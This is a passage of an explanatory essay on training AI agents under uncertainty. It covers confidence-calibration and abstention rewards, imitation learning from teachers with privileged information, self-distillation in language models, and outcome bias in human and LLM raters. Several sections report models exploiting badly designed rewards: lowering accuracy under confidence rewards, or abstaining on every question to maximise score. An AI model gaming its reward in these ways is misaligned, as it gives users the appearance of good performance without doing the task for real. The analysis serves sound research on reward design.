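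Models do exploit such mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed confidence rewards lowered accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, mostly on harder questions. The calculations above would predict this, because an honest attempt at a hard question has a low chance of success. Some rewards that avoided this problem still left models relatively overconfident, and others left them relatively underconfident.

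Damani and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that normally require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Accuracy was 63.0 percent when they trained on correctness alone and 62.1 percent when they added the Brier penalty. The penalty reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right from 0.37 to 0.03. This improvement only partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the gap was 0.21 with the penalty, 0.46 without it, and 0.40 for the untrained model.

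A small gap doesn't mean that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that was right 62 percent of the time and reported 62 percent confidence in every answer would have no gap. Another measure tracks how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means it is useless for this and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The new model scored 0.69 on the original task, compared with 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone, but this is still far from perfect.

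This method is close to scoring by the facts and choosing by the evidence, since the judge compares each answer with the truth and the model learns to report what its evidence supports. Damani and colleagues remark in a note that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power may still be uncertain. Their reward doesn't call for abstention, so it can't make the model abstain too often. If an adviser told Jill it was 50 percent confident that B was the cure, she could apply her own threshold and prescribe A.

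An agent that acts for itself also has to follow its own estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) checks this by asking a model for an answer, a numerical confidence and a decision about whether to abstain, while changing only the penalty stated in its instructions.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Another approach is to reward abstention directly. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if it didn't contradict documents retrieved from the web, and 0 if it did. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. This is still a verdict score, but the verdict is "contains no error" instead of "is the correct answer." In Jill's case, a verdict like this would give relief and a cure the same score, which is also the drawback of clipping the top of the scale.

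Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model that rarely abstained, and tested it on PopQA, a set of factual questions. After training, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent, so most of the abstentions replaced errors. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so training hadn't reduced its factual knowledge.

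Longer answers showed the same pattern. In biographies, the average number of factual claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Under the reward alone, the model could earn a perfect score by saying "I don't know" to every question, and any answer that might be wrong earns less on average. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues rely on a second term in the training objective, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. The original model usually answers, so the model can raise its score with the least penalty by abstaining where it would have been wrong and leaving its other answers alone. In one comparison, a weak penalty (0.001) let the model earn its reward with short, uninformative responses, while a stronger one (0.003) prevented this.

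Even the stronger penalty looks too weak to be the whole explanation. In theory, the policy that best satisfies the combined objective multiplies the original model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly. Answering is worth 0.9 and abstaining is worth 1, so with β at 0.003, training multiplies the odds of abstaining by e^(0.1/0.003), or roughly 300 trillion. Such a model would almost never answer the question. The training algorithm only approximates this objective, so the figure is a rough guide. But Chen and colleagues' model was clearly far from the theoretical policy, since it still attempted nearly half of the PopQA questions and got most of those wrong. They stopped training if performance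 on any general test fell by more than 10 percent, and that rule probably explains much of the difference.

Their results also complicate the case for amount scores, which are better than verdicts only if they measure the amount that the developer cares about. In place of the binary reward, they tried VeriScore, which is based on the proportion of the model's claims that the documents support. It worked less well than a single verdict on the whole response, although it seems more informative. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with the binary reward. Chen and colleagues found that VeriScore could reward irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong.

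Developers can also give a smaller reward for abstaining than for a correct answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. They gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward, r, for abstaining. By Chow's rule, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

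| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / "I don't know" (%) | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained, since a random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time and so also averages −0.5. Granite's behavior changed abruptly between rewards of −0.25 and 0. Before training it got 46.8 percent of the questions right, so answering everything would have earned it an average of 0.468 − 0.532 = −0.064, which is better than −0.25 but worse than 0. Qwen started at 67.5 percent, so answering everything would have earned it an average of 0.35, which is better than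 abstaining even at a reward of 0.3. A developer could calculate this average before training. If the abstention reward is higher, the model can improve its score by abstaining on every question, without learning which ones it can answer.

Granite abstained on every question when abstaining earned 0.3, which was probably too cautious even by its own reward. When abstaining earned 0, it had answered about 15% of questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, and abstained on 78%. The same behavior would have earned 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.324 at the higher reward, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining. This tiny difference may not be real, since Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. But even if it is, their training method can't easily correct a model that has stopped answering. It samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.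 If all eight are "I don't know," they score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

The opposite problem appeared on open-ended mathematics questions. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03 percent of them, too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. After training with r at −0.25, it never abstained, though its accuracy rose from 46 to 66 percent. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it to abstain before the reward training, by replacing the correct answers to a random 30 percent of its practice questions with "I don't know." With r at −0.5, this version got 35 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 39 percent. They count this as a success because it roughly halved the original model's errors. But compared with the version that never abstained, it made 8 fewer errors per hundred questions and gave 31 fewer correct answers. Its average reward was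 about −0.1, while the version that always answered would have averaged 0.32 under the same reward.

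## Copying a teacher that knows more

A developer can also train an agent by imitation learning, which doesn't require scores. A teacher (a person, a program or another model) shows which act it would choose in each situation, and the training algorithm makes the student more likely to choose the same one. This can be much faster than learning from scores, because the student gets an answer at every step instead of having to succeed by luck first. Developers often give the teacher privileged information, which the student won't have when it is used. For instance, a program that teaches a robot to cross a building may work out the shortest route from a complete floor plan.

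A teacher that knows which drug is the cure prescribes B to some patients and C to others. It never prescribes A, which only brings relief, because it can always choose the cure. It also never orders a test or spends a night reading journals, since it has nothing to find out. Under an amount score, Jill could try drug A and learn that it is worth 4. When she copies the teacher, she gets no score for A and sees only a long record of prescriptions that never includes it.

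### Averaging over what the student can't see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what such a student learns. The best it can do as a copy is to choose each act as often as the teacher does across all the situations that look alike to the student. They call this policy averaging, and write it as

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

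Here S is the true situation, f(S) is the part of it the student observes, and o is a particular observation. Each π gives the probability that the teacher or the student chooses each act. The result assumes the student can learn any policy that depends only on its observations.

This follows from how training usually scores a copy. When the teacher picks an act to which the student gave probability q, the student receives a penalty of −ln q. Suppose Jill prescribes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The teacher picks B half the time and C half the time, so her average penalty, called the cross-entropy, is −½ ln b − ½ ln c. Any probability she puts on A leaves less for B and C, without reducing the penalty itself. The penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when b and c are each one half. It would rise to about 4.6 if she gave A to 98 percent of her patients and each of the other drugs to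 1 percent, and it would be infinite if she always prescribed A, the best policy open to her.

At even odds, copying does as badly as a verdict score, with an average of −45. It does worse than a verdict score when Jill has some evidence. Suppose a blood test makes B 90 percent likely to be the cure for some patients. An agent trained on verdicts always gives them B, which is worth −1. An agent that copies gives B to 90 percent of them and C to 10 percent. Prescribing C to these patients is worth 1 − 90 = −89, so the copying agent averages 0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × −89 = −9.8. The developer could remove the extra loss by making the trained agent always take its most probable act, but that act would still never be A.

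Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. There is no gap when the student can tell from its own observations what the teacher will do. If the blood test identified the cure with certainty, Jill could copy her teacher exactly and cure everyone.

### Poisoned doors

The same paper describes a game called Poisoned Doors, in which an agent chooses among four doors. Door 1 has a lock, and opening it with the right code always earns 1 point. The other three doors have no lock. One of them, chosen at random for each game, earns 2 points, and the other two lose 2 points each. An agent that can't tell these three apart should open door 1, because guessing among them earns an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and opens it. A student that copies this teacher will guess among doors 2, 3 and 4,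 and lose two-thirds of a point per game on average.

Door 1 has the same role as drug A in Jackson's case, which Weihs and colleagues don't discuss. The agent knows that door 1 isn't the best door, and the teacher never opens it. The main difference is that Jill can prescribe A on her first day, whereas the agent must first find door 1's ten-digit code. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and a wrong one earns nothing. Training lasted about 300,000 steps, enough for fewer than 30,000 attempts.

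Agents that learned only from rewards scored 0, the score for a wrong code. Agents that only copied scored −0.59, close to the predicted −0.67. The usual ways of combining the two scored −0.17, better than copying but worse than rewards alone. (All scores are for the best of ten training settings, which would raise them slightly.) One common method is to copy first and switch to rewards later, but here that leaves the student with a habit of guessing that it has to unlearn before it can look for the code.

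The fourth method, which Weihs and colleagues call ADVISOR, scored 1, the highest average an agent without the teacher's knowledge can achieve. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by copying the teacher, using only what the student can observe. At each step, if this policy predicts the teacher's choice well, the student can reproduce that choice, so the student copies it. Otherwise, the student learns mostly from rewards. The weight on copying is e^(−αd), where d measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the teacher's and the developer chooses α.

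When choosing a door, the auxiliary policy can only give each of three doors a probability of one-third, so d is ln 3. With α at 4, the weight on copying is 1/81. The code is the same in every game, so the auxiliary policy can learn it, and d falls to zero at the keypad. Presumably the teacher supplies the digits once the student has chosen door 1, since the student would be unlikely to find them by chance.

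### Listening for the tiger

In a 1998 paper on planning with incomplete information, Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra used a problem with two doors. In its standard form, a tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the reward's door and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's, the same stakes as drugs B and C. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85 percent of the time.

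Opening a door without listening averages −45 points. After listening once, opening the door on the quiet side still averages only −6.5, the same as drug B at those odds, so the agent should listen again. If it keeps listening until one side is ahead by three reports, it will pick the right door about 99.5 percent of the time, which averages 9.4 points before the deduction for listening. It will have listened 4.2 times on average, and subtracting one point for each time leaves about 5.2 points, some 50 points better than guessing.

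The teacher knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door immediately and earns 10 instead of the 9 it would get by listening first. Its student therefore learns never to listen and opens a door at random.

Making the student listen once before each choice helps less than it should. Policy averaging will lead the student to open the door on the quiet side 85 percent of the time and the other door 15 percent of the time, for an average of about −18. The teacher's choices also give the student no reason to listen a second time, because the teacher always opens a door.

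Copying can slow a search in another way, as Weihs and colleagues show with a goal at one end of a corridor. Suppose each end is ten steps from the start and the student can see one step ahead. The student should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn around if the goal isn't there. It then reaches the goal in 19 steps on average. But the teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the games and right in the other half. A student that copies the teacher learns to choose left or right at random at every step until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average.

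They also tested a task with a direct equivalent of listening. An agent has to cross a grid with ten rivers of lava, and touching the lava ends the game. In some versions the grid is dark until the agent uses a switch. The teacher has a map and always takes the shortest path, so it never uses the switch. The highest possible score is 1.

| Training | Lights always on | Dark, switch works for good | Dark, switch works for one step |
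|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Copying only | 0.88 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Usual combinations | 0.94 | 0 | 0.04 |
| ADVISOR | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When the lights are on, copying works well even though the teacher has a complete map and the student doesn't. Copying fails only when the student must first do something the teacher never needs to do. Adding rewards in the usual ways doesn't help, probably because an agent in the dark almost never reaches the goal and so almost never receives a reward.

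### A language model with the solution in its prompt

In self-distillation, one language model is both teacher and student. The teacher has a worked solution in its prompt, and the student gets only the problem. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the student lacks computing time rather than facts, like the chess player who can't work out which sacrifice wins.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong. They varied what else the model saw with each problem and counted how often it used ten words that signal uncertainty, such as "wait," "maybe" and "check." Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

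| In the prompt besides the problem | Correct | Average length | Uncertainty words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses explain only part of the drop, because the rate of uncertainty words also fell, from 14 per thousand tokens to fewer than 5. "Wait" and "check" are like listening in the tiger problem. They make the response longer, and they come before a step that might reveal a mistake. A model that has been given the solution has little use for them.

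Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 responses it had written while seeing the solution, and separately on 800 it had written without help. All 1,600 were correct, so a verdict score would not distinguish the two sets. On AIME24, a set of problems from a hard American mathematics contest, the model's score fell from 54.79 percent to 51.04 after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.21 after training on the aided ones. On MATH500, an easier test, it fell from 92.19 percent to 90.93 with the unaided responses and to 65.52 with the aided ones.

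Those drops are far too large to be noise. But the unaided responses were also about six times as long, so the model may have learned to stop too early. To test the words more directly, Kim and colleagues penalized each of the ten wherever it appeared, even in correct responses, during ordinary reward-based training. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, although the damage was smaller than with self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could still express doubt in words that weren't on the list. The experiment is good evidence that something useful accompanies these words, but it could be checking rather than expressing doubt, since a model penalized for writing "check" may also do less checking.

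Self-distillation can also be on-policy, which means that the student writes the responses it is trained on. At each token, the teacher, which is given the solution, assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. When the teacher was given the full solution, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME24 fell by about 40 percent. Removing the reasoning from the solution reduced the damage, but the model still did worse than before training. Ordinary reward-based training raised its score from 54.7 to 56.0. When Kim and colleagues let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, the decline was steeper. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student produces a more confident teacher.

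In chemistry, the same method gives shorter responses and better accuracy than reward-based training. Kim and colleagues think this is because the chemistry questions are so alike. The 2,400 training questions are of only six kinds, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same six kinds. The mathematics training set has 14,000 different problems, and the tests use others. To check their explanation, they trained a model on sets of between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly raised the model's score on the training problems and made its responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation fell behind reward-based training. The model did worst on new problems when it had trained on the fewest problems.

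Policy averaging would explain the chemistry result. The method for balancing a reaction is the same every time, like the code for door 1, so a student can learn to match the teacher even though only the teacher sees the solution.

### The solution or the prompt?

Adding a solution to a prompt shows the model a writing style, a format and a typical length as well as the answer. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the answer from the effects of the rest by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint. They used three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and three sets of contest problems. The student improved in all nine combinations, and in eight it did better than any student whose teacher had the right solution.

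They tried several other prompts on the model with 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the 2024 contest shows how much the prompt matters.

| In the teacher's prompt besides the problem | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
| The same algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
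| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| Only the correct final answer | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

The model scored 23.2 percent before training. Ichihara and colleagues trained it only once for each prompt, so the differences among the top four rows may mean little. The last row is strange because if the teacher's prompt had been identical to the student's, the two copies would have made the same predictions at every token and training would have changed nothing. The instructions around the problem presumably lowered the score, which supports the researchers' view that the whole prompt shapes what the teacher teaches.

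Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, found another cause, unrelated to the solution. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out a long block of reasoning before they answer. The student lost an average of 16.9 points when it used this mode and its teacher didn't, compared with 2.8 points when both used it.

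They also compared prompts across five models with matched modes. When training used only the first 256 tokens of each response, a teacher given the right solution raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and one given an unrelated solution lowered it by 0.7. With 1,024 tokens, both lowered it by 1.0. Giving the teacher only the final answer lowered accuracy more, by 3.7 and 5.0 points. It hardly mattered whether that answer was correct. On one small model, wrong answers led to a score of 42.2 and right ones to 39.9.

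*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) shows that a teacher can use a solution it is given. The largest teacher in the paper solved 59 percent of a set of very hard problems with the solution in its prompt and none without it. It also recovered from a student's mistake 88.5 percent of the time with the solution, compared with 63 percent without it. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed their teachers a partial response containing a mistake and asked whether it was right so far, the teachers detected the mistake in only 13 to 25.5 percent of cases. A teacher can finish a problem correctly by following the solution without identifying where the student went wrong.

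Qiu and Agarwal then trained students that didn't use thinking mode with teachers that did. They ran each condition three times. Students whose teachers had only the problem outscored those whose teachers also had the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion one. The smallest model showed no clear difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode. The student learns to do some of what the same model could already do in thinking mode.

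These studies give more reason to doubt that the solution produces gains than to doubt Kim's account of the losses. Ichihara and colleagues saw accuracy decline in long training even when the teacher had the solution to a different problem, so privileged information can't be the only cause. But Qiu and Agarwal also tested a "purified" method, which reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. Students trained this way finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above where they started, while students trained in the standard way finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below. In another test, training students only on corrections that a teacher had written with the solution in view lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on one model and 2.4 on the other. Kim and colleagues found a larger drop of the same kind with their 800 responses.

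### Limiting what the teacher knows

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, connect this research to the imitation gap and suggest that it is safe to give the teacher privileged information if the student can reconstruct it from what it will observe in use. They cite a self-driving system whose teacher knew the exact position of everything on the road, while the student had only a camera but could recover most of what mattered from the image. The rule also fits the code for door 1 and the chemistry questions. It fits less well with the finding that wrong answers teach about as well as right ones, because a wrong answer gives the teacher nothing that the student could reconstruct.

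The simplest fix is to give the teacher only the student's evidence. A physician who knows no more than Jill prescribes A, and Jill can copy that perfectly. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, varying how far the teacher could see. The student learned a nearly ideal policy when both could see equally far, and a much worse one when the teacher could see a little farther.

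Slightly limiting what the teacher knows may not help. Suppose Jill's teacher sees a laboratory test, hidden from Jill, that identifies the cure 96 percent of the time. Following the test has an expected value of 9.6 − 4 = 5.6, which is better than A, so the teacher follows it. Jill copies a mixture of B and C and averages −45, as she would with an omniscient teacher. If the test is right only 90 percent of the time, following it has an expected value of −1. The teacher then prescribes A and Jill copies it, so she does much better than with the more accurate test.

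A student also learns less from a restricted teacher, and it learns nothing if the teacher is a copy of it with the same prompt and thinking mode. Good examples take more tokens to generate as well. On the 100 problems that Kim and colleagues used, the model wrote about 43,500 tokens per correct response without help, because it failed so often, and about 1,900 when given the full solution.

Hints and plans fall between these extremes. Robert and Qader report one comparison in which a teacher with step-by-step hints produced a score of 71.3, against 63.0 for a teacher with no extra information and 59.5 for one with the final answer. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not carry over to self-distillation. Someone also has to write the hints or pay for a model to generate them.

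### Following the teacher selectively

ADVISOR limits when the student copies the teacher, without changing what the teacher knows. The developer has to train an auxiliary policy, supply rewards as well as a teacher, and choose α. Early in training, the auxiliary policy predicts almost nothing correctly, so the student may ignore advice it could have followed.

Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that they designed some of their tasks to show the imitation gap. On more standard tasks, ADVISOR's benefit was smaller or absent. Agents trained with ADVISOR reached a given point in a simulated building 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for agents trained on rewards alone and 76.7 percent for those trained by copying. When the task was to find a named kind of object, the rate was 29.9 percent with ADVISOR, slightly below the 31.6 percent for rewards alone, and 13.6 percent for copying.

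A more basic weakness is that a student may be able to copy a choice it shouldn't make. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can listen only from the entrance to a hallway, and has to walk down the hallway before it chooses a door. The teacher always starts walking immediately. Since the first step is the same wherever the tiger is, the auxiliary policy predicts it perfectly and ADVISOR trains the student to copy it. When the student reaches the doors, it can't predict which one the teacher would choose, and it can no longer listen. The rescuers in the miners case make the same mistake if they block a shaft just because they know the omniscient adviser would block one.

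The purified method applies a similar idea to language models, but token by token instead of act by act. It runs the frozen model three times on every response: with the problem alone, with the problem and the solution, and with the solution alone. The third run shows which tokens the solution makes likely regardless of the problem, and the method discounts them. The method prevented the decline that Qiu and Agarwal saw in standard training, though its gains of less than two points are small for the extra computation.

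### Adding rewards

A student can use rewards to learn the value of acts that its teacher never demonstrates, provided the rewards are amount scores. Verdict scores that treat "I don't know" as an error would only reinforce the teacher's habit of never abstaining. The student also has to try the safe option often enough to learn its value, which is why rewards alone failed in Poisoned Doors.

Reward-based training can take far more computing time than self-distillation. Li and colleagues trained three models for 50 steps with each method on the same mathematics problems. Self-distillation took 0.66 hours of processor time for the smallest model and 2.2 for the largest, while reward-based training took 114 and 280. The extra time made little difference to the largest model's score, which was 64.1 before training, 60.8 after self-distillation and 63.4 after reward-based training. Self-distillation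 was faster almost entirely because it involves writing less text. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on an equalized budget in which a step of self-distillation took almost twice as long as a step of reward-based training.

Combining copying with rewards also means deciding how much each should count. Suppose a training algorithm gives equal weight to Jill's average score and to the cross-entropy penalty for failing to copy an omniscient teacher. Let g be the share of patients on whom she gambles, split evenly between B and C. A gamble scores 49 points less on average than A, so her average score is 4 − 49g. The penalty is −ln(g/2), which grows without limit as g approaches zero. The score minus the penalty is highest at g = 1/49. Jill then prescribes A to about 98 percent of her patients and still gambles on the other 2 percent, half of whom die.

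If the developer first divides every score by 100, she loses only 0.49 points by gambling, which is less than she gains by copying the teacher more closely, whatever the value of g. She therefore now gambles on every patient. If she were trained on rewards alone, the same rescaling would not have changed which drug she learned to prescribe.

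## Scoring by the evidence in practice

A judge who scores by the evidence has to decide whether to count the evidence the agent had, the evidence it could have had, or the evidence it should have looked for. These differ whenever the agent can gather information before it acts.

### The test Jill didn't order

Suppose a blood test would tell Jill for certain which drug is the cure, but its expense and discomfort count as a loss of 1 point. She skips it and prescribes A, the best prescription on the evidence she has. If she had run the test and prescribed the cure, she would have earned 10 − 1 = 9 points instead of 4. Whether training gives her a reason to run the test depends on what the judge scores.

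| What the judge scores | Skip the test, prescribe A | Run the test, prescribe the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the best prescription on the evidence she had by then? (1 for yes) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value of the prescription on that evidence, minus the cost of any test | 4 | 9 |
| Shortfall of her whole plan from the best plan open to her at the start | 5 | 0 |

As with Kiesewetter's night of research, the first score gives Jill no reason to test, because it measures only whether a choice fit the evidence, not what the choice was worth. The second score is also based only on the evidence she had when she wrote the prescription, but it rewards testing because a prescription is worth more when she knows it will work.

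The third score covers the whole policy. The judge compares the plans that were open to Jill before she ordered anything. "Test, then prescribe the cure" is worth 9 whichever drug the test identifies, so Jill could have known it was the best plan without knowing the result.

Judging Jill by all the evidence she could have had would be too strict. If the only available test were a biopsy that took 8 points off her score, testing would leave her with 2, which is worse than the 4 she would get by prescribing A at once. The blood test takes off only 1 point, but it could be a waste too. If it were right only 90 percent of the time, A would remain the best prescription whatever the result, and Jill would lose the point for information she couldn't use. At 96 percent, following the test is worth 5.6, or 4.6 after subtracting the point, which is slightly better than 4.

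*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) suggests that people are bad at judging decisions by the evidence available at the time. In one experiment, 41 participants rated physicians who decided whether to order an X-ray for a woman with a 5 percent chance of cancer. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is 20 percent or more. The X-ray detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20 percent of healthy patients. Out of 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, and so would 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result therefore raises the chance of cancer only to 40 in 230, or about 17 percent. No result could change the treatment, and the X-ray has a cost and a risk. Yet on a scale from −30 to 30, participants gave an average of 14 to physicians who ordered it and about −5 to physicians who rightly didn't,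 so an agent trained on ratings like these would learn to order useless tests.

The summary of psychological theories of blame in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits the distinction between evidence an agent could have had and evidence it should have sought. In the model the paper attributes to Malle and colleagues, blame for unintended harm depends largely on whether the agent had both the capacity and the obligation to prevent it. Jill had the capacity to order the biopsy but no obligation to do so.

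The distinction matters most for wilful ignorance, which means avoiding evidence because it might call for something unwelcome. Suppose a developer tells a software agent that a database is a disposable copy and asks it to delete the records. Deleting them scores 1 point if the database is a copy and −1,000 if somebody has connected the agent to the live one by mistake. Leaving them alone scores 0. A quick look at the activity log would show which database it is, but would subtract 0.1 points.

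If such mistakes happen once in 5,000 times, deleting without looking has an expected value of about 0.8, which makes it the best choice on the evidence the agent already has. But looking first is worth about 0.9. If the database turns out to be live, a judge of the whole policy can therefore fault the agent for not looking, while a judge who counts only the evidence the agent had can't. If the mistake happens only once in 100,000 times, looking first has a lower expected value than deleting right away. The judge of the whole policy would then excuse the agent, although the company has lost just as much data. The fully informed judge marks the deletion wrong in both cases.

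### Judging by the result

A judge who has chosen the right evidence to score by still has to find out what it was. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision-maker has, information that only the judge has, and information they share. Normally only the judge knows the outcome, because the decision-maker has to choose before it happens.

Outcomes are still useful for judging how well an agent decided when the judge can't see the agent's evidence. Imagine that every physician in a hospital has prescribed drug B. Half of them first ran a test that made them 99 percent sure it was the cure, and the other half guessed, with an even chance of being right. A judge sees only the prescriptions and the results. The chance that a physician guessed is 50 in 51, or about 98 percent, if the patient died, and 50 in 149, or about a third, if the patient recovered. A judge who has already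 seen the test results learns nothing more from the outcome about how well the physician decided.

Baron and Hershey therefore looked for outcome bias in cases where the judge already knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct"). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and add five years to his life expectancy, but the operation kills 8 percent of patients. His physician decided to operate. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

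The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the description revealed, which could excuse their ratings. To rule this out, another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated a man's choices, such as taking an 80 percent chance of $300 instead of a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, that choice averaged 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The ratings also depended on what the option he rejected would have produced. When he took the certain $200, his choice averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A judge who knows that B would have cured John is in a similar position to participants who knew the gamble would have won, and might mark Jill down for prescribing A even while trying to judge her by her evidence.

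A much larger replication found the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On the original seven-point scale, the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes definitely or probably shouldn't count, and their averages were 1.71 and 0.96. The large majority were neutral or thought that outcomes should count, whereas nearly all the students asked in 1988 thought they shouldn't. If a developer simply asks hired raters whether a decision was good, many will probably rate the result instead.

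In training, the luck in these ratings averages out, as it does for any score that depends on results. The greater danger is that raters use too narrow a scale. Suppose a rater gives 1 to drug A, 2 to drug B if the patient recovers and −3 to drug B if the patient dies. If B has a chance p of being the cure, its average rating is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is above 1 whenever p is above 0.8. The agent will then gamble on B when it is 85 percent sure that B is the cure, which is the same error that mild clipping caused. A rater who ignored the result and rated B below A at those odds would not cause this error.

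### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to rate other models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known faults of such judges. This is a tendency to check the final result and overlook errors in the reasoning that led to it. A judge with this fault can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, which is a problem even when scoring by the facts and defeats the purpose of scoring by the evidence.

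A recent experiment tested something close to outcome bias in language models, though it measured the lessons they write instead of the ratings they give. Some agents keep notes on past tasks and read them before new ones. For *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 routine tasks, such as exporting data, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the run a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from this run. In a fresh session, the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools, then chose a tool for the next run.

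When the better tool had failed by chance, models given a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. They did so 0.4 percent of the time when given an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success instead. In all three conditions, the model had information that the last run had failed and a record showing that the tool that failed was still the better one. The lesson from the failure added only a judgment that the earlier choice had been a mistake.

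Part of this may be reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken, and half of the records didn't rule that out. In the other half, failures were described as independent, and the effect was much smaller, at 4.2 percentage points against 18.1. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and below 10 points in the other five. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect from lucky successes of the worse tool.

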